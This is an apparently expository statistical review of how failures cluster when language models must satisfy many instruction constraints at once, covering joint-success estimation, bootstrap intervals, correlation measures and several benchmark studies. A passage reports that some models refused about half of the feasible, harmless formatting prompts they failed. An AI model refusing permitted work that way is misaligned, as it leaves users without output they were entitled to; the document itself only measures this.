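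The paper reports tests of eight models on prompts with eight assignments. Without filler text before the question, their recall ranged from 27% to 96%, with a median of 54%. At 54%, the bounds allow joint recall anywhere from 0% to 54%. If errors were independent and recall were equal for every assignment, joint recall would be 0.7%. At 96%, the bounds narrow to 68% and 96%, and the same assumptions would give 72%. To measure joint recall, a test would have to ask for all the assignments in one episode and account for the effect of earlier answers on later ones.

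High enough recall on each assignment can still guarantee joint recall. The chance of any error across m assignments stays at or below ε if the model recalls each one with probability at least 1 − ε/m. For ten assignments and a 5% chance of any error, that is 99.5%. Assuming independence would lower the requirement only to 99.49%, so a developer gains almost nothing from the assumption at this level of reliability.

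### Equal pass rates

These comparisons hold the marginal pass rates fixed. A change to a real system can alter those rates as well as how failures are distributed across prompts. In that case, a stronger correlation does not necessarily mean that more prompts pass every constraint.

Suppose a software fault makes the even system return an empty response on 10% of prompts, and an empty response fails all ten constraints. The other prompts are unaffected. Each constraint's pass rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, and φ rises from 0 to 0.66 because the new failures all fall on the same prompts. The independence product and joint success were both 59.9% before the fault. The product falls to 20.9% and joint success falls to 53.9%, so joint success is now 33 points above the product even though fewer prompts pass every constraint.

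## How should the excess over the product be measured?

A developer can count joint successes directly, but has to estimate the product of the marginal pass rates, which is the joint rate expected under independence. A poor estimate can make independent failures look clustered or hide real clustering. Most of the work therefore goes into getting the right marginal rates.

### The procedure

1. Run one model on prompts that all have the same number of constraints, and keep the whole grid of passes and failures.
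2. For each constraint, calculate the marginal pass rate over the prompts that contain it.
3. For each prompt, multiply the marginal pass rates of the constraints in that prompt.
4. Average these products over all prompts to get the independence product for the set.
5. Subtract that average from the measured joint success rate.
6. Resample whole prompts to get an interval for the difference.

Step 3 matters because benchmarks often draw each prompt's constraints from a larger pool. Suppose a pool has three constraints with marginal pass rates of 90%, 80% and 50%, and 300 prompts use two constraints each, with 100 prompts for each pair. The products are 72%, 45% and 40%, which average 52.3%. If 168 of the 300 prompts pass both constraints, joint success is 56% and the excess is 3.7 percentage points.

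Step 6 uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by recalculating it on random redraws of the data. Each redraw picks 300 prompts with replacement from the original 300, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it keeps all of a prompt's marks together. After a few thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the recalculated excesses form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters of related results in the same way. Here, the interval would extend about 2 points either side of 3.7. The interval for joint success alone would extend 5.6 points either side. The excess varies less because redraws with many easy prompts raise both joint success and the product, so much of the variation cancels.

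Some benchmarks reuse the same task with different constraints. Harada and colleagues attached between one and ten instructions to the same 216 task descriptions. To compare the excess at five instructions with the excess at ten, a developer should resample the descriptions and keep all the prompts built on each one together.

Each constraint also has to appear in many prompts. If every constraint appeared only once, every marginal pass rate would be 0% or 100%, so the product for each prompt would equal its actual result and the excess would always be zero. If two constraints appear together on the same five prompts and nowhere else, the measured excess understates their covariance by a fifth on average.

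Empty responses need a separate label in the grid because each one fails every constraint at once. Xu and colleagues count them as failures. Almost all the empty responses in their data came from five proprietary models, which returned nothing about 4% of the time. If two constraints otherwise each passed 95% of the time, independently of each other, empty responses at that rate would create an excess of 3.5 points. The excess is real, but a developer might remove it by fixing a timeout or a content filter.

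### Shortcuts that give the wrong product

The table shows what happens when a developer skips part of the procedure. The numbers are invented, and failures are independent in every row, so the correct excess is always zero. Each prompt has two constraints unless the row gives another number. Rows with two kinds of model or prompt have equal numbers of each.

| Shortcut | Actual pass rates | Joint success | Product from the shortcut | Apparent excess |
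|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool two models | 90% for one model, 30% for the other | 45% | 36% | +9 points |
| Use one average rate | Two constraints at 90%, or two at 50% | 53% | 49% | +4 points |
| Use one average rate | One constraint at 90% and one at 50% | 45% | 49% | −4 points |
| Use single-constraint rates | 95% alone, 80% together | 64% | 90% | −26 points |
| Use single-constraint rates | 70% alone, 80% together | 64% | 49% | +15 points |
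| Pool one- and two-constraint prompts | 90% with one, 60% with two | 90% with one, 36% with two | 70% with one, 49% with two | +20 and −13 points |

For two constraints, pooling models creates a false excess equal to the variance of the pass rate across models, which here is 0.3², or 9 points. A customer who uses only one of these models would never see this excess. Calculating the excess for each model and then averaging the results avoids it.

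When one average pass rate replaces the separate rates, the direction of the error depends on which constraints appear together. The average creates a false excess if easy constraints share prompts with other easy ones. If each prompt mixes easy and hard constraints, the average can hide a real excess, so that a true excess of 4 points in the third row would appear as zero. Drawing constraints at random from a pool also tends to hide some of the real excess. In the earlier example with three constraints, the average rate is 73.3%, which gives a product of 53.8% instead of 52.3%. Xu and colleagues take this shortcut when they raise a single pass rate to the power k, although average pass rates in their benchmark range from 19.7% to 53.1% across families of constraints.

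Harada and colleagues found that, for text prompts with ten instructions, products of pass rates measured on single-instruction prompts missed the actual joint success rate by 34 points on average, while products of rates measured on ten-instruction prompts missed it by 2. The rates don't always fall as constraints are added. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40.7% of Xu and colleagues' constraints on tasks with one constraint and 46.9% on tasks with two, so using the single-constraint rate would roughly double its apparent excess on tasks with two.

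Pooling prompts with different numbers of constraints mixes prompts on which the same constraint has different pass rates. In the last row, two-constraint prompts account for two thirds of the marks, so the pooled rate is 70%, which is lower than the rate on one-constraint prompts and higher than the rate on two-constraint prompts.

### A check with one constraint

When each prompt has only one constraint, passing that constraint is the same as passing all of them, so the excess must be zero for any model. Any other figure comes from an error in the product. In the last row of the table, the excess differs from zero by 20 points.

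Vasileva states that the observed pass rate equals the product of the marginal rates when a prompt has one constraint, but a chart in the same paper shows an excess of 26 points. A likely cause is that the marginal rates were calculated from all prompts, regardless of how many constraints they had. The average pass rate was 70.7% on prompts with one constraint but 42.8% over the whole benchmark.

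A product can pass the check and still be wrong. If a developer pools the two models in the table, the pass rate with one constraint and the product are both 60%, so the error doesn't show until there are two constraints. Running the check on each model separately reveals it, because the stronger model appears to have an excess of 30 points and the weaker one a shortfall of 30. Similarly, checking each constraint separately reveals the error of using a single average rate for all of them. The check can't detect the use of single-constraint rates, because those rates are correct when there is only one constraint.

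### Comparing measures of dependence

Two measures compare the share of prompts that pass every constraint with the product: the difference between them and their ratio. The φ coefficient and the intraclass correlation measure how strongly the marks are correlated. The table gives all four measures for the clustered system. For the even system, the ratio is 1 and the other three are 0.

| Measure | Clustered system | What it misses |
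|---|---|---|
| φ for a pair of constraints | 0.47 | Dependence among three or more constraints |
| Intraclass correlation for whole prompts | 0.47 | Positive and negative correlations that cancel |
| Difference from the product | 30.1 points | How large a difference the pass rates allow |
| Ratio to the product | 1.50 | How many prompts are affected |

φ is also hard to compare between pairs, because it can reach 1 only if both constraints have the same pass rate. If one passes more often than the other, some prompts must pass the first and fail the second, so the two columns of marks can't match. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a finance paper, derives the limits for any two pass/fail outcomes. When p₁ is the higher pass rate, the upper limit simplifies to

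largest φ = √(p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)))

For pass rates of 95% and 50%, the largest possible φ is 0.23, which occurs when every response that breaks the easier constraint also breaks the harder one. A developer might mistake this for a weak link. The lower limit is usually above −1. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) shows that with equal pass rates, φ can reach −1 only if both are 50%. If both are 75%, φ can't fall below −1/3.

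Geneticists have the same problem when they measure how often two gene variants occur together. *Windfalls and pitfalls* warns that the squared correlation usually can't reach 1, because its maximum depends on how common the variants are. A common remedy is to divide the difference from the product by the largest difference the frequencies allow. This gives 1 in the example with rates of 95% and 50%, but the rescaled measure can also reach 1 by chance. If one constraint fails on only two of 100 prompts and the other fails on 50, both of the first constraint's failures will fall among those 50 about a quarter of the time, even if the constraints are independent.

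The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, summarises all pairs in one number. A developer can calculate it from V, the variance of the number of constraints passed per prompt, and p, the constraint-level pass rate:

ρ = (V / (kp(1 − p)) − 1) / (k − 1)

If the constraints failed independently and had equal pass rates, V would be kp(1 − p). For the clustered system, this formula gives 0.475, but V is 2.5, so ρ is 0.47. This estimate of ρ is misleading if pass rates differ between constraints. A system that always meets nine constraints and meets the tenth half the time has a ρ of −0.05, although its failures are independent. Replacing kp(1 − p) with the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the constraints corrects this.

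Since ρ averages over pairs, it can be close to zero when some pairs of constraints are positively correlated and others are negatively correlated. Like φ, it doesn't determine the share of prompts that pass every constraint when there are more than two.

The difference from the product is the easiest measure to interpret, because an excess of 4 points means that four more responses per hundred prompts pass every constraint. However, the difference can be small just because the pass rates limit how large it can be.

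The ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can become very large when almost nothing passes. If eight constraints each have a 40.7% pass rate and fail independently, the expected number of clean responses in 200 prompts is 0.15. One clean response would make the ratio 6.6, and none would make it zero. The difference, reported with the pass rates and the number of constraints, is therefore a better main result than the ratio alone.

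### Fewer independent observations

Clustering also makes the constraint-level pass rate less precise. Rearranging the formula for ρ shows that V is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times its value under independence. The constraint-level pass rate is the average number of passes divided by k, so its variance grows by the same factor. This factor is called the *design effect*, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish.

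Suppose a developer tests 100 prompts with ten constraints each, and 95% of the 1,000 marks are passes. Treating the marks as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the correct interval is ±1.9 points and the marks carry as much information as 526 independent ones. For the clustered system, the design effect is 5.3, the interval is ±3.1 points, and the marks are equivalent to only 190 independent ones.

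Adding constraints to each prompt can't make up for having too few prompts. As the number of constraints per prompt, k, grows, the information from one prompt approaches that of 1/ρ independent marks, which is ten when ρ is 0.1 and about two for the clustered system.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect for grouped questions. The standard error, which sets the width of the interval, grew by a factor of 3.05 on a benchmark with many questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on one that translates each mathematics problem into several languages. With ten versions of each problem, the factor of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28. Miller's correction adds up the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same group. A developer can apply it to constraints by treating each prompt as a group.

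The correction is less reliable for small tests. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a standard minimum. It also notes that when a study compares language models in general, each model is a group, and with 11 to 20 models, a significance test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, because they rely on the central limit theorem, a large-sample approximation. One of its alternatives is a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

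### Hard prompts and bad responses

Failures can coincide because a prompt is hard or because one response went wrong. A model that writes six sentences instead of five may break two constraints on an ordinary prompt and meet both on the next attempt. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the model meets each constraint on a given prompt. The covariance then has two parts:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(q₁, q₂) + average covariance within a prompt

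The first part comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, and the second from dependence within a response. With only one response per prompt, we can measure only their sum. In the earlier table of 100 prompts, a φ of 0.5 could come from a few hard prompts, or from occasional bad responses to prompts that are all equally hard.

Repeated runs can separate the effect of prompt difficulty from that of dependence within a response. A developer runs each prompt several times, then pairs the result for constraint 1 in one run with the result for constraint 2 in another. The paired results share a prompt but not a response, so their covariance estimates the part due to difficulty. Subtracting it from the covariance within the same run leaves the part due to dependence within a response. If the same-run covariance is 4.5 points and the cross-run covariance is 3, difficulty accounts for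 3 points and dependence within a response for 1.5.

Repeated runs also make a measured rate more precise, but only by reducing the variation between attempts at the same prompt. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

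Of the two invented systems, the even one gains much more from running each prompt five times instead of once. With 100 prompts, the standard error of its joint success rate falls from 4.9 points to 2.2, because its prompts are all equally hard and another run is as useful as another prompt. The clustered system's standard error stays at 3.0 points, because its easy prompts always pass and its hard ones almost never do, so more runs only repeat the first result. Treating its 500 responses as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 1.3 points.

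The runs must keep the randomness of normal use. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks its most likely next word. Repeated runs are then nearly identical, so a bad response makes the prompt look hard, and the second part of the covariance seems to disappear. Miller also warns that lowering the temperature can increase the variation between questions. In a true/false test with evenly spread chances of success, setting it to zero triples that variation, because every question becomes a certain pass or failure. Vasileva ran the main tests at a temperature of zero, so the φ values from those tests cannot separate hard prompts from bad responses.

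## What have tests of language models found?

Most tests of real models have found that the share of prompts passing every constraint is higher than the product of the individual constraints' pass rates. The size of this excess depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the product. Xu and colleagues found a modest excess in all 14 models they tested. Vasileva concluded that failures are nearly independent, but also reported joint success rates several times higher than independence would give.

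| Test | Prompts | Constraints per prompt | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, format rules | 1,245 | 1 to 3 | Programs |
| Xu and colleagues, content and manner | 1,471 | 1 to 20 | Mostly language models |
| Vasileva | 4,083 | 1 to 12 | Programs |
| Harada and colleagues, writing | 2,160 | 1 to 10 | Programs |
| Harada and colleagues, code | 3,000 | 1 to 6 | Programs |
| Purpura and colleagues, product texts | 4,000 | 1 to 20 | Programs and a language model |

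The count for Vasileva excludes 444 prompts that were designed to be impossible. The newest models in these tests include GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the four papers covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so the size of the excess in those models is unknown.

### An excess in all 14 models

Each of Xu and colleagues' format tasks is a conversation with four to ten user turns. The constraints arrive at different turns, and a program checks whether the final response meets all of them. Typical constraints fix the exact position of a keyword or limit the response's length to a range. Every model's task pass rate was higher than its constraint-level pass rate raised to the power of the number of constraints, by an average of 3.0 ± 0.9 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 ± 2.3 points with three.

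The published pass rates allow a rough check of whether constraint failures are correlated. On tasks with two constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 met 46.9% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would meet both constraints on 0.469², or 22.0%, of tasks. The measured rate was 27.6%, which is 5.6 percentage points higher. The table repeats this calculation for five of the models.

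| Model | Joint success, two constraints | Product | Excess | Joint success, three constraints | Product | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 40.8% | +1.7 | 31.6% | 22.1% | +9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.4% | 30.8% | +1.6 | 22.8% | 11.8% | +11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.6% | 22.0% | +5.6 | 15.3% | 7.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.4% | 10.4% | +4.0 | 7.0% | 3.3% | +3.7 |
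| Qwen3 32B | 9.8% | 7.0% | +2.8 | 4.2% | 1.9% | +2.3 |

Across all 14 models, the same calculation gives average excesses of 3.4 and 6.3 points, close to the published figures. The standard deviations between models are 1.1 and 2.2 points, so the published ± values are probably standard deviations too, not margins of error.

Only 457 tasks have two constraints, so the margin of error for a single model is about 2 points either way, and the two Gemini results at two constraints could be chance. Their results at three constraints are too large to be chance, even with a margin of about 4 points. All the models answered the same tasks, so 14 positive results are weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be.

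With two constraints, the excess corresponds to an average φ of about 0.15. The values range from 0.06 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Could the way the tasks were built explain the excess?

Xu and colleagues used one average pass rate for all constraints, which creates a false excess if easy constraints tend to appear in the same tasks. However, they drew constraints from the whole collection, and random draws create almost no false excess. If both constraints in every two-constraint task had come from the same family, such as rules about sentences, the false excess would have been about 1.7 points, more than half of the 3.0 reported.

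They then had a strong model attempt each task up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. This filter could have changed which constraints appear together. An invented example shows the likely effect. Suppose the model meets easy constraints 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, independently, and each task draws two at random. The filter keeps nearly all tasks with two easy constraints, 53% of those with one of each, and 8% of those with two hard ones. On the remaining tasks, the model meets both constraints 42.4% of the time, but squaring its average pass rate per constraint gives 45.3%. The filter creates this 2.9-point shortfall, even though the constraints are independent, because most of the hard constraints it keeps are paired with easy ones.

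The filter also removes tasks on which every constraint is nearly impossible to meet, and these would have contributed to a real excess. Both effects suggest that the excess would have been larger without the filter.

All 14 models met a larger share of constraints on tasks with two constraints than on tasks with one. A likely reason is that this filtering keeps a two-constraint task only if a single response can meet both constraints, which favors easier ones.

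Two models filtered the tasks, but this makes little difference to the excess. GPT-5.4 solved 1,010 of the final tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved the other 235. Most models scored higher on those 235, by up to 12 points. Even if pass rates on individual constraints also differed by 12 points, mixing the two groups would add only about 0.2 points to the excess at two constraints.

Empty responses matter more for the three Claude models. On 77 tasks, about 6% of the total, at least three of the 12 Claude and open-weight models returned nothing. The open-weight models returned only three empty responses in the whole test, so all three Claude models must have returned nothing on nearly all of these tasks. Xu and colleagues mention that some providers filter certain prompts and return an empty response. If the 77 tasks are spread evenly across tasks with one, two and three constraints, removing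 them lowers the excess for Claude Opus 4.6 at two constraints from 5.6 to 4.4 points.

Most of the excess therefore seems to be real, but its cause is less certain. Xu and colleagues attribute it to tasks that make every constraint hard. As evidence, they point out that of the 1,168 tasks that nearly every model answered, 36.0% were solved by no model and 3.9% by all 14. If all tasks had been equally hard for any given model, and the models had failed independently, only about 1.6% would have gone unsolved by every model.

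Tasks clearly differ in difficulty, but that doesn't show that the constraints within a task become hard together. About 46% of the tasks have only one constraint, so they are only as hard as that constraint. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed it in all 369 attempts. Almost every model will fail a task that combines this constraint with an easy one, even if the two constraints fail independently.

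Conversation length doesn't seem to be a source of shared difficulty. Models met constraints about as often after ten user turns as after four, whether the constraint came early or late. The earlier replies are a more plausible source. Xu and colleagues fixed these replies in advance, and in their published example the replies already follow the constraints given so far. A model that imitates good earlier replies could meet several constraints at once.

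Xu and colleagues could test for shared difficulty with their existing data by pairing one model's result on the first constraint with another model's result on the second, as Li did for network traffic. If the results still agreed more often than expected by chance after allowing for the types of constraint, the tasks themselves would be making both constraints hard.

### Requirements about content and manner

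Xu and colleagues' second set of tasks contains requirements such as keeping a persona or admitting the limits of the model's knowledge. The models met 90.6% of these, compared with 37.5% of the format rules. The paper doesn't compare joint success with the product for this set, but its figures are enough for an estimate.

On tasks with 10 to 14 requirements, the models met every requirement 42% of the time on average. These tasks have 11.4 requirements on average, and raising each model's pass rate on individual requirements to that power gives an average product of 26%. The excess is about 16 percentage points, far more than for the format rules. It is larger because the tasks have more requirements and the pass rates are higher, not because failures cluster more strongly. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of about 0.12 would produce this excess, slightly less than the average of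 0.15 for pairs of format rules.

Some of this clustering could come from the judges. Language models graded about 80% of the requirements, and each judge graded all of those in a task in one call, so its overall impression of a response could have influenced several marks. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, which reduces the influence of any one judge but not of a tendency they share. Even the two judges that agreed most often disagreed on about one in 18 of the requirements they graded.

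Judges can also be too lenient. Harada and colleagues used both programs and a GPT-4o judge to check responses to writing prompts that each had five instructions. According to the programs, 57.4% of responses met all five, while the judge passed 81.5%.

### Are failures "nearly independent"?

Vasileva called failures nearly independent because the correlation between them (φ) averaged only 0.067 and was within 0.05 of zero for 54% of pairs. These values come from prompts with at least four constraints, drawn from a collection of 36. Vasileva rejected combinations that no response could satisfy.

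The results for eight constraints don't support that description. The share of prompts that passed all eight was far above the product of the individual pass rates, although combining results from strong and weak models could account for much of the gap. The table shows separate estimates of that effect and the remaining gap, calculated from the published pass rates.

| Estimate for eight constraints | Joint success |
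|---|---|
| One average pass rate for all models, independent failures | 0.075% |
| Each model's own pass rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model's own pass rate, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Measured rate | 5.7% |

The second estimate takes the share of constraints each of the 15 models met, raises it to the eighth power, and averages the results. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that average. It met 80.2% of constraints, so it would pass all eight 17.1% of the time if its failures were independent. The third estimate uses the beta-binomial model and Vasileva's average φ, but the measured rate is still twice this estimate.

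Results for individual models also show a large excess. For each model, Vasileva reports the smallest number of constraints at which joint success falls below 50%. This number is seven for GPT-5.5, so the model must have met every constraint on at least 50% of prompts with six constraints. It met 85.8% of the individual constraints on six-constraint prompts, so independent failures would give a joint success rate of 0.858⁶, or 39.9%. The excess is therefore at least 10 points. The same reasoning gives at least 17 points for Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints and at least 13 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with three.

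These minimum values depend on the assumption that easy constraints don't tend to share prompts, which may not hold because Vasileva's compatibility check rejected about a third of combinations with four constraints and about 82% of those with eight. If easy constraints are more often compatible with each other, part of the excess comes from which constraints share a prompt. Multiplying the constraints' pass rates separately for each prompt would show whether this is the case.

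Vasileva calculated an excess for each number of constraints, but used an unsuitable product. The excess is 26 points with one constraint, where it should be zero, and falls to about 4 points with eight constraints and 1 point with twelve. Vasileva probably used each model's average pass rate over the whole benchmark, because a product based on that rate would give about 25, 4 and 1 points.

Such a product is too low for short prompts, where models meet more constraints than average, and too high for long ones. It is about right at eight constraints, where the pass rate is close to the benchmark average. The 4-point excess there is consistent with the difference between 5.7% and 1.5% in the table.

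With twelve constraints, the error hides most of the clustering. In the test, 1.4% of responses passed every constraint, while the pass rates measured at twelve constraints give an average product of 0.004%. Vasileva takes the excess of 1 percentage point as a sign that failures have become approximately independent, but the excess is small in percentage points because so few responses pass everything.

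Vasileva also misreads the sign of φ, treating a negative value as evidence that two constraints are easier to meet together. A negative φ means that fewer prompts pass both constraints than the product of their pass rates predicts. Only one pair had a φ below −0.05, while about 278 had one above 0.05.

### Constraints that depend on the same feature

The three highest φ values in Vasileva's benchmark come from constraints that depend on the same part of the response. The highest, 0.517, is for including a table and including a bulleted list, which both depend on the document's format. The second, 0.501, is for the pair described earlier, in which both constraints fix the number of sentences. The third, 0.490, is for using a given number of integers with a given sum and using a given number of distinct numbers, and one stray number can break both.

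Vasileva tested this explanation by grouping constraints according to the feature they depend on, such as sentence structure or the numbers in the text. The absolute value of φ averaged 0.113 for pairs of constraints in the same group and 0.058 for pairs in different groups, a difference too large to be chance. When Vasileva grouped the constraints by broad category instead, such as "lexical" or "structural", the averages were 0.087 and 0.067, a difference that could be chance.

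Shared features can't explain all of the clustering, because constraints in different groups are also correlated. Nearly all the correlations are positive, and φ averages about 0.055 for constraints in different groups. That is weak for any one pair, but the effect adds up over the many pairs in a long prompt. We would expect a small correlation between almost all constraints if some responses fail as a whole.

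### Responses that fail as a whole

Refusals are one example. On prompts that were possible to satisfy, about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals to attempt the prompt. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for Grok 4.1, the Llama models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A refusal breaks most constraints at once, including those that require a table, an exact word count or an acrostic. It can still meet a few by accident, such as a ban on digits. The explanation in a refusal can also break a constraint. GPT-5.2 failed 493 prompts that banned a letter, and in 443 of these it refused and used the letter in its explanation.

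Running out of output tokens has a similar effect. Vasileva allowed most models 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, and some used so many on reasoning that they had too few left for the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with this limit and second with a limit of 16,384. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme case. When Qwen3.5 9B reasoned before answering and always chose the most likely next token, it fell into repetitive loops and used up its budget on 907 of 1,245 tasks. The developers' recommended settings cut such failures to 2.1% of tasks.

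Missing tags can also make a whole response fail. Vasileva told models to put their final answer between two tags and used a program to check only the text between them. If the tags were missing, the program checked the entire output, including any reasoning, and the extra text could break limits on words, sentences and letters at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro met the constraint on 90.5% of prompts that had only one, so either missing tags didn't always cause a failure or they were less common on those prompts.

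Vasileva suggests that missing tags explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success rate and constraint-level pass rate are both 22.4% over the whole benchmark. If the two rates were equal at every number of constraints, each response would have passed either all of its constraints or none. But a prompt with eight constraints counts eight times in the overall constraint-level rate and once in the overall joint success rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 80.8% of constraints on prompts with one constraint and 12.1% on prompts with eight, so the prompts with more constraints pull its overall constraint-level rate down. Comparing the overall rates therefore exaggerates how strongly its failures cluster.

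Taking the median φ across models can hide these failures. With 15 models, the median is the eighth-highest value, so a few models can have very strong clustering without changing it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had frequent refusals or missing tags. At eight constraints, the measured joint success rate was 3 points above the estimate that included a correlation of 0.067, and these five models could account for all of that remaining gap. If every failure in the five models had been a complete failure, they would have contributed 7 points to the average joint success rate. Vasileva doesn't report their joint success at eight constraints, so their actual contribution is unknown.

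Errors in the checking programs can also make failures cluster. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures in an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 constraints and found problems with about 10% of them. In one type of error, the program mistook the contents of a code block for sentences, so a response could fail several sentence rules at once. In another, a model wrote an essay without the letter "j" and then added a note saying it had avoided "j". The answer tags were meant to prevent such notes from counting.

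A later audit found that the program sometimes read the wrong pair of tags, which affected at least 7,581 results across all types of constraint. Vasileva corrected this error and most of the others before the final analysis. One known fault remains in the constraint that requires models to put items in order, where about 27% of sampled failures were actually correct.

A developer can remove some of these failures by raising the limit on output length or using a better way to extract the answer. The excess may then shrink even though more prompts pass every constraint, as with the software fault in the earlier example.

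### Predicting joint success

Harada and colleagues tested how well different formulas predict joint success. Their ManyIFEval benchmark adds up to ten instructions to writing tasks, and StyleMBPP adds up to six style rules to programming problems. Using six models, they fitted each formula on about half of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

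| Method | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 instructions | Code, 3 rules | Code, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of pass rates measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Product of pass rates measured together | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial model | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression on the number and type of instructions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

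The small errors in the second row suggest that clustering had only a small effect in these tests, but they don't rule out an excess of a few points. Each number of writing instructions was tested on about 109 prompts. With a joint success rate near 50%, chance alone would produce an average error of about 4 points for each model, the same as the error with five instructions. An excess like the 3 points Xu and colleagues found with two constraints would therefore be hard to detect. The published errors also don't include direction, so they can't show whether joint success was usually above or below the product.

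The small errors with the most instructions are even less informative. With six code rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the line limit only 2% of the time, so its joint success rate could be at most 2%, and correlation could barely raise it above the rate expected from independent failures.

This line limit also helps explain why the beta-binomial model did so badly with six code rules. The model allows prompts to differ in difficulty but assumes that all rules are equally hard. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet always met the other five rules, its constraint-level pass rate would be about 84%. Six independent rules with that pass rate would give a joint success rate of 34%, and the beta-binomial model can only predict a higher one. The actual joint rate can be at most 2%, the pass rate for the line limit. For a benchmark with one very hard constraint, knowing each constraint's pass rate matters more than allowing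 for correlation.

Logistic regression avoids this problem by predicting joint success directly. The simpler version assumes that the log of the odds of passing everything changes by a fixed amount with each added instruction. About 500 writing samples or 300 code samples were enough for it to give stable estimates. When Harada and colleagues fitted it on prompts with up to nine writing instructions, it predicted joint success at ten with an average error of 3 points. When they fitted it only on prompts with up to five, the error was 15 points.

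A developer could use this method to estimate joint success without measuring correlations. But its accuracy is weak evidence about whether failures cluster, because the fitted curve already includes the effect of any clustering.

### Positive and negative correlations

Besides the "synergistic" pairs discussed earlier, Purpura and colleagues found negatively correlated pairs, which they called "conflicting". Their strongest positive correlations were much higher than the average in Vasileva's benchmark, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

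Many of Purpura and colleagues' programs gave partial credit between 0 and 1, so some of their correlations aren't φ coefficients for pass/fail marks. Their pairwise measure also pools all responses, whether the prompt had two constraints or twenty. This pooling creates a spurious positive correlation between two constraints that are both met less often on longer lists. Vasileva avoided this by accounting for the number of constraints when calculating φ.

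The negative correlations may arise because Purpura and colleagues allowed conflicting constraints to appear together. They chose up to 20 constraints from a collection of 21, so conflicts were often unavoidable. For example, one constraint requires a body of two or three paragraphs, and another requires the body to be organized into lists. A response that follows one closely is more likely to break the other.

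The other three groups removed many such conflicts. Harada and colleagues combined only compatible instructions, Vasileva rejected impossible combinations, and Xu and colleagues discarded tasks that a strong model couldn't solve in eight attempts. Their results therefore can't show how common negative correlations are in ordinary prompts, where nobody has checked whether the constraints are compatible.

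## How bad are the failures that remain?

If clustering leaves the average number of violations unchanged, fewer prompts fail, but those that do have more violations on average. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm several violations do in one response.

### Fewer failing prompts, more violations in each

Severity is the number of constraints a response violates, counting only responses with at least one violation. Clean responses add nothing to the total, so

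average violations per prompt = P(at least one violation) × average severity

Both invented systems average 0.5 violations per prompt. The even system, where every prompt is equally hard, fails 40.1% of prompts, with an average of 1.25 violations per failed prompt. The clustered system, which fails only on the hardest tenth of prompts, fails 10.0% of all prompts, with an average of 5.0 violations per failed prompt.

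Severity can vary widely for the same average number of violations. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) uses the result that constraints with equal pass rates can produce any distribution of violation counts with the average those rates imply. With an average of 0.5, severity could be as low as 1, if half of all prompts had one violation each, or as high as 10, if 5% of prompts broke every constraint. The joint success rates would be 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, which are the limits given earlier for ten constraints that each pass 95% of the time.

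Safety engineers use the same identity with harm in place of the number of violations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The paper multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average harm on those tasks, a formula it credits to Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Low, medium and high harm count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an agent that does low harm on 40% of tasks has the same risk, 0.10, as one that does high harm on 10%. The paper also reports the two factors separately, and it leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

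### The worst prompts

The clustered system has fewer prompts with any violation, but more with two or more.

| Violations on one prompt | Even system | Clustered system |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40.1% | 10.0% |
| At least 2 | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 | 0.006% | 6.2% |

Out of a million prompts, about 64 have five or more violations in the even system, compared with about 62,000 in the clustered system.

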